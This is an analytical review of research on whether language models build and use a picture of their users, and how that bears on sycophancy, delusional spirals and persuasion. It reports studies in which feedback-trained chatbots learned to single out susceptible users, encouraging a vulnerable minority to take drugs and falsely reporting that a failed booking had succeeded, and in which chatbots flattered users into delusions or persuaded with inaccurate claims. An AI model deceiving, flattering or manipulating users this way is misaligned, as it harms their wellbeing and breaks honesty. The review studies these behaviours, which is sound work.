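If a model forms its picture of the user only when it needs one, it may seem to keep no memory of the user and just reread the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar argument about the Assistant by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch argues that only the transcript and the model's weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting character.

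Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention lets a model use its earlier activations as well as the earlier words. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens), each carrying 128 numbers. Their editing experiment supports this reply, since it changed the Assistant's persona without changing the transcript. A similar experiment on the model's representation of the user would edit the stored activations for the owner's first, panicked message, then check whether the model still wrote gently several turns later.

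People don't keep everything they know about each other in mind either. Someone can go weeks without thinking about a friend's nut allergy, as long as they remember it when choosing a restaurant. By the same standard, a picture of the user that is rebuilt on demand is a user model if it includes the right information when it's needed.

The model's picture of the user may not always come back. Kamdar's users returned to the subject of their belief, which gave the model a strong cue to look back at what they had said. Suppose Biscuit's owner mentions early on that money is tight, and ten messages later asks which scan would give the clearest picture of the heart, without mentioning money again. A friend who had the owner's situation in mind would bring up the price, but a model that looks back only for details related to the question might recommend the most expensive scan.

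## Can models predict what a user will say or do next?

A friend who remembers that money is tight for Biscuit's owner can guess how the owner would react to hearing that the best scan is also the most expensive, and how that reaction would change if the friend suggested a cheaper scan first. Predicting how a user's reaction depends on the reply is the most direct test of whether a model simulates the user, because a summary or a record of the owner's beliefs is the same whichever scan the chatbot recommends.

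A model might write a believable user reaction when researchers ask for one but be wrong about how real people react. Even if it predicts real people well when asked, it might never work out a reaction while composing an ordinary reply. Each of these abilities therefore needs its own evidence.

### Letting the model write the user's turn

Chatbot software normally stops the model at the end of its reply. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, let it carry on. Each of 11 open models answered a question, and the researchers then added the marker that opens a user's turn and had the same model write the next message:

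u = M(q, a)

where q is the question, a is the model's answer and u is the message it writes for the user. A *genuine follow-up* is a message that reacts to something specific in the conversation, such as a complaint that a poem is shorter than the 350 words the user asked for. Repeating the question, continuing as the assistant or setting an unrelated task doesn't count. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged the messages and agreed with human annotators 90.5 per cent of the time.

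Eight of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and differ mainly in size. The table shows their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Temperature* controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it picks each token with the probability the model gives it.

| Qwen3.5 model | Maths accuracy | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 |
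|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 41.6% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| 2B | 62.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| 4B | 86.5% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| 9B | 89.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% |
| 27B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 22.0% |
| 35B | 95.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| 122B | 95.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| 397B | 96.8% | 0.8% | 18.0% |

Accuracy more than doubles from the smallest model to the largest, while the rate of genuine follow-ups at temperature 0 stays near zero. Follow-up rates were somewhat higher on other tasks. On a set of expert-level science questions, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models wrote genuine follow-ups 17 to 21 per cent of the time at temperature 0, and Qwen3.5-9B did so 13 per cent of the time.

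At temperature 0, a model always writes the most probable continuation, while a higher temperature lets less probable ones appear. Qwen3.5-27B gives a fair amount of probability to a real follow-up on GSM8K, but it never writes one at temperature 0 because another continuation is more probable. That continuation is usually a copy of the original question, which made up 78.5 per cent of the Qwen models' messages. The gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's answer, and GLM-4.7, the remaining model, often wrote planning notes. Raising the temperature made almost no difference for gpt-oss-120b on GSM8K, where its rate of real follow-ups reached only 0.1 per cent.

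To check that the measure responds to the answer, the researchers cut off at least the last quarter of each one. Genuine follow-ups on GSM8K rose from 1 to 55 per cent in GLM-4.7 and from 0 to 24 per cent in gpt-oss-120b, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed at zero. One of GLM-4.7's messages was "Complete your answer." Adding a question such as "What do you think?" to the end of the answer also raised gpt-oss-120b's rate from 1.3 to 25.7 per cent on an instruction-following test.

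Some models' predictions of the user's next message depend on the reply. But almost any user would ask for the rest of an unfinished answer, so a model can predict that request with one rule and no information about the person. A test of simulation would have to vary the user as well as the reply.

### What chat training might hide

A model that writes poor user messages may still have a forecast of the user's reaction in its activations. Many of the dialogues used in post-training may end after a single answer. A model trained on these could learn that the user marker is always followed by a new request, and write one even if its activations contain a good guess about how the user would react. Post-training can certainly affect what a model writes as the user, as it did when Claude had to continue the user's message about a coin toss.

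Shekkizhar and colleagues accept much of this. They say their test measures what a model writes, not what it represents, and that a shortage of multi-turn training may be one cause of the low scores. Two of their results suggest that models often have the ability but don't use it. Qwen3.5-2B almost never wrote a genuine follow-up on the benchmark tasks, but did so 36.7 per cent of the time when continuing conversations about health.

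The other result comes from training the same model to collaborate, using about 5,000 examples of multi-turn conversations about maths and adjusting the model only on the assistant's turns. Follow-ups on the instruction-following test rose from 1 to 48 per cent, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9 to 40.3 per cent. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded replies that led to better conversations, reached only 10 per cent but kept its accuracy. The training probably made the model more likely to use knowledge of users it already had. It seems unlikely that so little training taught it from scratch how users react, especially as it was never trained to write their messages.

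A low score is therefore weak evidence against simulation. A high score isn't strong evidence for it either, because a message can respond sensibly to an answer even if the actual user would not have said it.

### Assistants make odd users

Developers often need simulated users to test their chatbots, and they usually prompt another chatbot to play the user. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared this method with training a model specifically to play the user. They trained versions of Llama on about 344,000 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's messages, given a short description of what the user wanted.

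They measured how well each model predicted real users' messages by its *perplexity*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | everything before it))

where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between seven equally likely tokens. On chats from PRISM, which the models had not trained on, the 8-billion-parameter user model scored 7.4 and the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 of the same size scored 36.3. Training worked better when it started from a base model than from one that had already learned to be an assistant.

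In another test, the user asks a multiple-choice trivia question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who has just asked the question presumably can't answer it. When GPT-4o played the user, it offered an answer about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the trained user model. Simulation theory predicts this kind of mistake, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4o's training makes it answer questions whatever role it is playing.

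Results from Naous and colleagues suggest that a better assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user, at least among the older models they tested. Their stronger conclusion, that better assistants make worse user simulators, has mixed support. GPT-4o was much worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at staying in the user's role, but it was better on three of the six measures, including the variety of its opening messages. The larger of two Llama chat models was also better on three of the six, though two of those margins were tiny.

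The choice of simulated user affects how well a chatbot scores. As the assistant, GPT-4o got 74.6 per cent on maths and coding tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4 per cent when the model trained to simulate users did. Part of the drop may come from faults in the trained model, which left out more of the necessary information and added far more demands that were not in the original task.

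### Predicting what someone says next

A model can sound like a user more easily than it can predict what that user will say. In *SayNext-Bench*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict how athletes would answer questions at press conferences. Each model received the interviewer's question and a video of the athlete listening to it. The predicted answers shared few words with the real ones (overlap was below 20 per cent) but usually matched their emotion and intention (scores were about 0.7 to 0.9).

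Few people would expect a word-for-word match, so the emotion and intention scores are more informative, but they may be high because athletes tend to react to wins and losses in similar ways. On a collection of acted conversations, GPT-4o matched the emotion only 52 per cent of the time and the intention 40 per cent. When people compared four models' predictions for the press conferences, they chose GPT-4o's as the closest 27 per cent of the time, barely above an equal share of 25 per cent. A small model fine-tuned on press conferences did better, at 34 per cent.

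If people's reactions depend on what they believe and feel, a model that infers those beliefs and feelings first should predict the reactions better. In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write descriptions of a user's beliefs, goals, emotions, values, stance and way of communicating before predicting their response. During training, another model scored both the descriptions and the predicted responses against what the real person had written.

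HumanLM scored an average of 13.2 out of 100 on six collections of real responses, including news comments, emails and chats with assistants, compared with 10.4 for the best alternative. Models trained only to imitate users' text did worst. They copied people's tone well but often expressed the opposite opinion.

The improvement was smallest on chats with assistants, the setting that matters most here, where HumanLM scored 6.1 and the best alternative 5.8. The chat data had no user profiles, so the model had less information about these people, and a chat can continue in many reasonable ways. In a separate study, 111 people wrote a response to a Reddit post and compared it with three models' predictions of what they would say. HumanLM's prediction was the closest for 41 per cent of them.

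Having more of a person's history seems to help models predict what they will say. *Before You Say It* (2026) used people's everyday conversations to predict what they would say next. Predictions based on patterns in the person's past conversations scored 0.597, compared with 0.463 without history. A "cross" condition, which presumably used someone else's patterns, scored 0.460, so the benefit probably came from information about the person being predicted.

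### Groups are easier than individuals

A model can predict that most owners will be upset by the news of a heart murmur and still have no idea which owners will take it calmly. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested the first kind of prediction. They combined 20 datasets of people's choices and opinions and asked 45 models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer. The score is

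S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

where P is the real split, Q is the model's prediction and U is an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Suppose 70 per cent of people agree with a statement and 30 per cent disagree. An even split is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 58 and 42 is off by 12, so it scores 40. (In practice, the researchers divide by the average for the whole dataset, since the formula fails when people really are evenly split.)

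The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Larger models did better, but more reasoning before answering didn't help. Post-training improved predictions on questions where most people agree but made them worse on questions where people are divided. Current models may well score higher, since the models tested are at least a generation old.

Describing the people whose answers a model is predicting helps most on divisive questions. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts with personal attributes predicted the spread of answers better when the answers varied more. Without those attributes, models did better on questions where people mostly agreed.

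To predict an individual, a model has to know how that person differs from the average. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured this by subtracting the average answer to each question from both the person's answer and the model's prediction:

d = answer − average answer to that question

R² = (correlation between people's d and the model's d)²

A model that predicts the average answer for everyone can come close to most people's actual answers, but it scores zero on this measure because it doesn't distinguish one person from another.

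The paper's first version reported that models explained 3.05 per cent of the individual variation in a large set of survey experiments. The most they could have explained was an estimated 53.6 per cent, based on how consistently people answered when they took a survey twice. A revised version gives slightly different figures, shown below with accuracy scores out of 100, which are comparable only within a row.

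| Data | Model | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 survey experiments | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey that people took twice | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election surveys | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social science studies | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

In every row, the average answer was a more accurate prediction than the model's, even though the model had a description of the person. This explains how earlier studies could report impressive accuracy for "digital twins" of real people. The models still learned something about individuals. Predictions shuffled between participants never explained more than 0.03 per cent of the variation in 10,000 attempts.

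In the survey that people took twice, stable reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8 per cent of the individual variation. General tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything, accounted for only 6.4 per cent, and the rest was noise. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific reactions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent.

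That comparison is demanding because the model never saw those answers. Ahn and colleagues can't tell whether the descriptions lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. The model did much better on policy questions, perhaps because the descriptions included related views.

If the same is true of people's reactions to a chatbot, a few general estimates of the user won't predict them well. Knowing that Biscuit's owner is anxious does little to help predict whether they will object to a scan, an operation or a change of diet. A remark about a previous pet that died under anaesthetic would help much more. Chats sometimes contain such remarks, so a model may predict some users better than it predicts survey respondents.

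Poor predictions about individual users don't rule out simulation, because a simulation can be as crude as the one in the worked example with novices and experts. Most current evidence of accurate prediction is about kinds of people rather than particular individuals.

### Does the model forecast the user while it writes?

So far, researchers have asked models for all of these predictions. A chatbot that uses a prediction to choose its reply has to make that prediction without being asked, before it finishes the reply.

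Models seem to represent some of what they themselves are about to write. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict features of a model's response from its activations at the end of the prompt. The probes predicted the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They predicted length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. Prediction was more accurate near the beginning and end of a response than in the middle.

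Some of this information may be obvious from the wording, since a request for a detailed history of Rome usually gets a long answer. Dong and colleagues also leave open whether the model uses these representations to produce the response. Even if it does, it could plan a gentle reply by following a rule about worried users, without predicting that the owner would panic at a blunt one.

More recent studies have also mostly looked at the model's own behaviour. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes to predict later tokens, such as an upcoming rhyme, and *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) predicts the activations the model will have while it answers. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts whether the model will change its own answer on the next turn.

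The closest result comes from models that listen and speak at the same time. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) gives an example in which a user has just said "pros and", and the model's middle layers already indicate "cons". The model anticipates the user's next word, but that word only completes a familiar phrase and isn't a reaction to anything the model might say.

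No published study appears to have decoded a user's next reaction from a model's activations while the model writes its reply, so it remains an open question whether models predict these reactions without stating them.

To test whether a model anticipates the user's reaction while writing a reply, researchers could save its activations partway through, let it finish, and then have it write the user's next message many times. They would train a probe to predict from the saved activations whether those messages express relief, confusion or annoyance. The generated messages are a better target than the real user's reaction, which may depend on things the model can't know. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) found that probes fail when the answer depends on knowledge the model doesn't have.

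The probe would have to beat the text-only baseline. Its readings should also differ between users who receive the same reply, and those differences should match the ones in the model's written reactions. Finally, the researchers would change the activations so that the probe predicts annoyance instead of relief, and check whether the model revises the rest of its reply.

### Forecasts in writing

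Models that reason in writing can forecast a reaction without any hidden process. A model could write that the owner will probably panic if it mentions surgery first, and then begin with the good news. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for this kind of forecast. The model receives information about the user, the conversation so far and a possible reply, and predicts what the user (or a software tool) would say next. A program could run this prompt on several replies and compare the results, which would count as simulation even if the predictions were poor.

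The same paper warns that language models used as judges can give high scores to predictions that aren't meaningful. Asking people what they did after each reply would be slower but more reliable.

In some cases, forecasting can happen only during training. The collaboration method used on Qwen3.5-2B simulates how conversations continue and rewards replies that lead to good conversations. A model trained this way may learn to ask clarifying questions because they worked well with simulated users. It may later ask them without predicting how the current user will respond, even though its replies look as if it had.

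An experimenter could test whether a written forecast affects the reply by changing "the owner will panic" to "the owner will be relieved" in the model's reasoning and checking whether the reply becomes blunter. The model might have forecast the owner's reaction even if its reasoning never mentions it, since Dong and colleagues' models carried information about the length of their answers that they could not report.

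## How much manipulation is possible with or without a simulation of the user?

A chatbot that can't predict how its user will react may still manipulate them, because training can already have favored replies that work on similar people. This *approval route* to manipulation needs only a summary of the user. Suppose developers train a chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings, and anxious pet owners approve of replies that tell them not to worry. Training will make those replies more likely whenever the user seems to be an anxious pet owner, whether or not there is something to worry about.

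On the *forecast route*, the chatbot predicts how Biscuit's owner would react to each of several replies, then sends the one most likely to achieve some aim, such as selling the expensive scan. This requires simulating the owner. The expected harm differs between the two routes.

| | Approval route | Forecast route |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it harms | People who resemble those on whom a tactic worked in training | Anyone whose reactions the model can predict |
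| How new the tactics are | A few tactics, repeated from user to user | Tactics can be invented for one person |
| What increases the harm | More training on approval, better recognition of types of user | Better forecasts, more information about the person, more replies to compare |

If a model has a harmful aim and manipulates users by forecasting their reactions, greater capability makes it more dangerous almost by definition. When manipulation instead comes from training on users' approval, the quality of the ratings may matter more than capability, so a weak model trained on bad ratings could do more harm than a strong one trained on good ones.

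### Learning to single out gullible users

The clearest demonstration of the approval route is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it to write more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones.

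In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. When every user did this, the chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds. When only 2 per cent did and the rest approved of sensible advice, the chatbot still learned to encourage the 2 per cent, while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of users.

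The model could tell the groups apart because each chat came with background on the user, which hinted that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged when the background didn't mention gullibility, so any recognisable difference between the groups may be enough. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

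None of this requires the chatbot to forecast a user's reaction. Training samples replies at random and reinforces those that users like, so the trial and error happens before a real user arrives. Training can only reinforce replies that the model already writes sometimes, which limits how inventive the tactics can be.

A chatbot trained by trial and error can still learn to get around a safeguard. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to lie and say the booking had gone through. When the researchers had another model filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot mostly stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

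Similar problems appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights. The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated and rated replies more consistently than people would. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which training on feedback from human annotators taught models to mislead those annotators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but annotators usually reveal little about themselves, so it doesn't test whether models learn to target a susceptible minority of real users.

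### How agreement can delude a rational person

Training chatbots on approval can harm users even when the chatbots don't target anyone in particular. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training makes chatbots sycophantic in general, and some users have become convinced of outlandish ideas over weeks of agreement. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether bad reasoning explains these cases, using a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly.

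The user wants to know whether vaccines are dangerous. They are safe, but she starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely. In each round she voices an opinion, and the probability that she says vaccines are dangerous equals her current belief that they are. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence and mentions one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot tells her whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.

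Each piece of evidence is weak. It points the right way 60 per cent of the time and the wrong way 40 per cent, so the user, who takes the chatbot to be impartial, multiplies or divides her odds by 0.6/0.4:

new odds = old odds × 1.5 (evidence for danger) or old odds ÷ 1.5 (evidence against)

One piece of evidence for danger raises her belief in it from 50 to 60 per cent. This makes her more likely to voice that opinion, and so to receive more support for it. Once she has heard 12 more pieces of evidence for danger than against, she puts the odds of danger at about 130 to 1 (1.5¹²), and is over 99 per cent sure of something false.

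This almost never happened within 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the simulated conversations with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, the rate was significantly higher than with the impartial chatbot.

Two remedies reduced the problem but did not solve it. A chatbot that could report only true evidence still misled users by choosing which truths to mention. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them did much better, especially when it flattered them often enough for them to notice. But these users were misled more often by the chatbot limited to true evidence than by the one that could make things up, probably because selective truth makes the bias harder to notice.

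In the formal definition, the sycophantic chatbot picks the claim that would most increase the user's belief in what she has just voiced, but it can do this without predicting her reaction. Every piece of evidence on her side moves her by the same amount, so the rule "mention something that supports the user's last message" produces equivalent replies. The chatbot has no goal of convincing her of anything and needs no memory of her. It can delude even the wary user, although it chooses its replies on the false assumption that she suspects nothing.

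The user in the mathematical model gets evidence only from the chatbot, whereas a real user can also ask a doctor or read a newspaper. The result therefore shows that delusional spirals don't require bad reasoning, but it doesn't show how common they are.

### What happened in real spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with the researchers' labels.

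More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages had some mark of sycophancy. That figure is a little inflated because it includes summaries of what the user had said, which a good listener also provides. A more informative figure is the 37.5 per cent of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas. The chatbots often rephrased the user's idea, extended it, and told the user that they were unique and that the idea had great implications. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages.

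We would expect this sort of repetition from the approval route, where each reply amplifies whatever the user has just written. The study of verbalized assumptions found that models often assume users seek validation. A model that assumes this about everyone doesn't need to work out what would move a particular person. However, the researchers designed their labels to capture recurring themes, so the labels could easily have missed a tactic that a chatbot used on only one person.

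*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore et al., 2026) uses logs from 19 such users to estimate how a delusional message affected later ones. A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and halved in 0.8 turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve, so it had time to build up. On average, this accumulated effect roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion, more than any other influence in the analysis.

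A chatbot that continues a delusion because its own earlier messages endorsed it isn't planning around the user. It resembles the Qwen model whose persona depended partly on its own earlier turns. The estimates come from the order of messages, not from an experiment, so a change of topic that affected both the user and the chatbot could explain some of the pattern.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models do better by having them write the next reply in 589 excerpts from these kinds of conversations. Every model produced fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original transcripts contained. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of those transcripts, did better than them, partly because the researchers had chosen conversations that went badly. Larger models, newer models and models that reasoned for longer were not consistently better. GPT-5.4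 gave delusional replies more often when the excerpt was longer. The harm didn't rise or fall steadily with capability, which fits the approval route better than the forecast route, although developers have also been working to reduce this harm.

### A target who has to be asked

To manipulate someone by forecasting their reactions, a persuader has to know what that person believes and wants, and work out which reply would change their mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game, MindGames, in which such forecasting is the only reliable way to win.

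The persuader has to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, such as the speed of AI development. That makes nine facts, four of which the target doesn't know. To win, the persuader must reveal two specific missing facts without revealing either of the other two, and it can't lie. The target is a program that always makes the rational choice, answers questions honestly and volunteers nothing. The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in the *revealed* version, but has to ask in the *hidden* version. Revealing facts at random wins at most 7.5 per cent of games.

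OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent of revealed games, compared with 22 per cent for human players. In hidden games, people won 29 per cent, 11 percentage points more than the model.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. Some played a role with assigned values, while others followed their own values.

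| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

In the hidden version, o3 did no better than chance against the program but persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did. Its success with people did not come from learning more about them. When targets had assigned values, o3 asked 0.4 questions and revealed 4.4 facts per hidden game. The same messages would have persuaded the rational program in only 2 per cent of those games. People may have responded to rhetoric, volunteered what they wanted, or gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose by it.

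This is good evidence that a model can persuade people without working out what they think, but weaker evidence that o3 can't simulate a target. In the revealed version, o3 was given the target's state and had to predict which facts would change the target's choice, and it succeeded 65 per cent of the time. It struggled to discover that state by asking questions. Poor planning over several turns could also explain the failure, and newer models may ask better questions.

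A chatbot with stored memories of its user is closer to the revealed version of the game than to the hidden one. With people who followed their own values, o3 succeeded in 43 per cent of the 23 games where what they wanted was hidden and 94 per cent of the 18 where it was revealed. That would be a very large benefit from knowing the person, but the samples are small, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games.

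### Personalisation and other ways to persuade

The largest experiment on the question found that personalisation made language models only slightly more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to change their minds. For some participants, the model also received their initial opinion and their reasons for it. In two of the studies, it also received nine further details, such as age, ideology and party.

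The researchers measured opinions on a 100-point scale of agreement. The table compares personalisation with other changes they made.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply by forecast, open models | 2.32 |
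| Choosing each reply by forecast, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Having a conversation instead of a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

No version of personalisation added more than 1 point. Telling the model to provide facts increased the total shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points, and each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to provide facts, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Telling the model to draw out the participant's views before arguing was less effective than simply telling it to be persuasive.

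Of the large experiments so far, the one behind the two forecasting rows comes closest to the forecast route. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, predicted how persuasive each would be, and the software sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. Forecasting reactions can therefore make a model more persuasive, at least when someone builds a system to do it. But giving the forecaster the participant's details also added less than a point. It seems to have learned mainly which replies persuade people in general, and in the open models it favoured replies with more claims.

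All the models could still adapt to what participants wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure only the benefit of giving them extra information in advance. Part of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation may come from the model responding to the person.

A smaller experiment seemed to contradict these results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant would agree more strongly with their opponent after the debate were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who did not have them. When GPT-4 did not have the facts, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, which was not statistically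 significant.

The original paper also reported that personalised GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive than the ordinary version. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is still 48.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. Personalisation may have made no difference or a large one, so the study no longer conflicts with the tiny average effect in the larger experiment.

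Other results are mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages matched to people's personality, moral values or politics influenced attitudes and intentions across seven sub-studies. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals brought in more donations than generic ones in one study but not in the other. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that some large studies find little benefit from personalisation over a strong generic prompt. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement, because personalisation adds less when the generic argument is already good. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results also differ because researchers personalise messages in very different ways.

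### Thin data or similar people?

The usual reply to the weak results is that today's experiments give models too little information. It is hard to tell from someone's age and party what would persuade them, but a year of their private chats might reveal a great deal. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that a persuader with personal information has more options than one without it, so the useful question is which kind of personalisation helps most and by how much.

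The most that personalisation could add depends on how differently people react. If f(u, r) is how far reply r moves user u, then

greatest possible gain = E[maxᵣ f(u, r)] − maxᵣ E[f(u, r)]

where E is the average over users. The first term picks the best reply for each person, and the second picks one reply for everybody. Suppose there are two arguments. Half of users move 10 points on hearing the first and 6 on hearing the second, and for the other half it is the reverse. Either argument moves people 8 points on average, and choosing perfectly for each person moves them 10. Personalisation could therefore add 2 points. If the persuader picks the right argument only 60 per cent of the time, the average is 8.4 and the gain falls to 0.4. If everyone reacts the same way, even perfect information adds nothing.

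A small gain like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment could mean that people respond to political arguments very differently but the model had too little data about them, or that people respond in much the same way. Better data would increase the gain only in the first case.

Picking the wrong argument for everyone would move people only 6 points, less than a generic message would. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* found the same pattern with donations, where messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A manipulator with a poor picture of its user might therefore do better to ignore that picture. Models currently predict individuals' reactions badly, which may be one reason personalisation adds so little.

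Some evidence supports the thin-data reply. A person's past answers or conversations help predict what they will say much more than a short description does. In MindGames, o3 did best when it could see the target's values. But participants in the large experiment had explained their opinions in their own words, and these explanations still helped very little, even though they gave fairly specific information about how to argue with each person.

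Few experiments have tried richer data. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. A good test would give the persuader a participant's real chat history, a stranger's history, or no history, and tell it to use about the same number of facts each time. If the persuader did no better with the participant's own history than with a stranger's, it would be hard to blame the result on a lack of data.

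### When adaptation becomes manipulation

When a chatbot explains heart murmurs in plain words because Biscuit's owner is a novice, it uses its user model to influence the owner, but nobody would call that manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by how the influence works. Rational persuasion offers evidence the person can examine, while manipulation deliberately gets around their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

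This is hard to apply from the outside. In nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, how often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to measure their effect, and a change of mind may result from a good argument. The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply to the approval route, where a chatbot may mislead someone without aiming at anything.

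A more usable criterion is whether the user would still accept the reply after learning what the chatbot had inferred about them, why it chose that reply and what it left out. The owner would accept plain language, and would accept hearing the good news first as long as the bad news followed. They would object if they learned that the chatbot had detected their anxiety and exaggerated the danger to sell a scan.

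The criterion also covers cases that look like honest argument. The truthful flatterer in the vaccine example gives only correct facts, but the user would stop relying on them if she knew how the chatbot had chosen them. A political persuader that floods someone with evidence appears to respect their reason until they learn that more than a third of its claims are inaccurate. A thumbs-up can't show whether such cases meet the criterion, because people give it before they know any of this, and the customer with the imaginary ticket was also satisfied.

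Informed acceptance doesn't require telling people everything. An owner who says they would rather not hear survival rates has agreed to the omission. Informed acceptance is harder to judge when someone is in the middle of a delusion, since they might welcome the flattery even after an explanation. It makes more sense to ask what they would have accepted before the conversations began, or what they think after recovering. Many people in the Stanford study made that judgement when they handed over their logs as a record of harm.

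Some users notice that a chatbot flatters them and like it anyway. Chandra and colleagues quote one who described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". If that user really understands how the flattery affects their beliefs, it counts as adaptation under the criterion, not manipulation. It may still be objectionable if it harms them.

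## What does a model's picture of its user mean for oversight?

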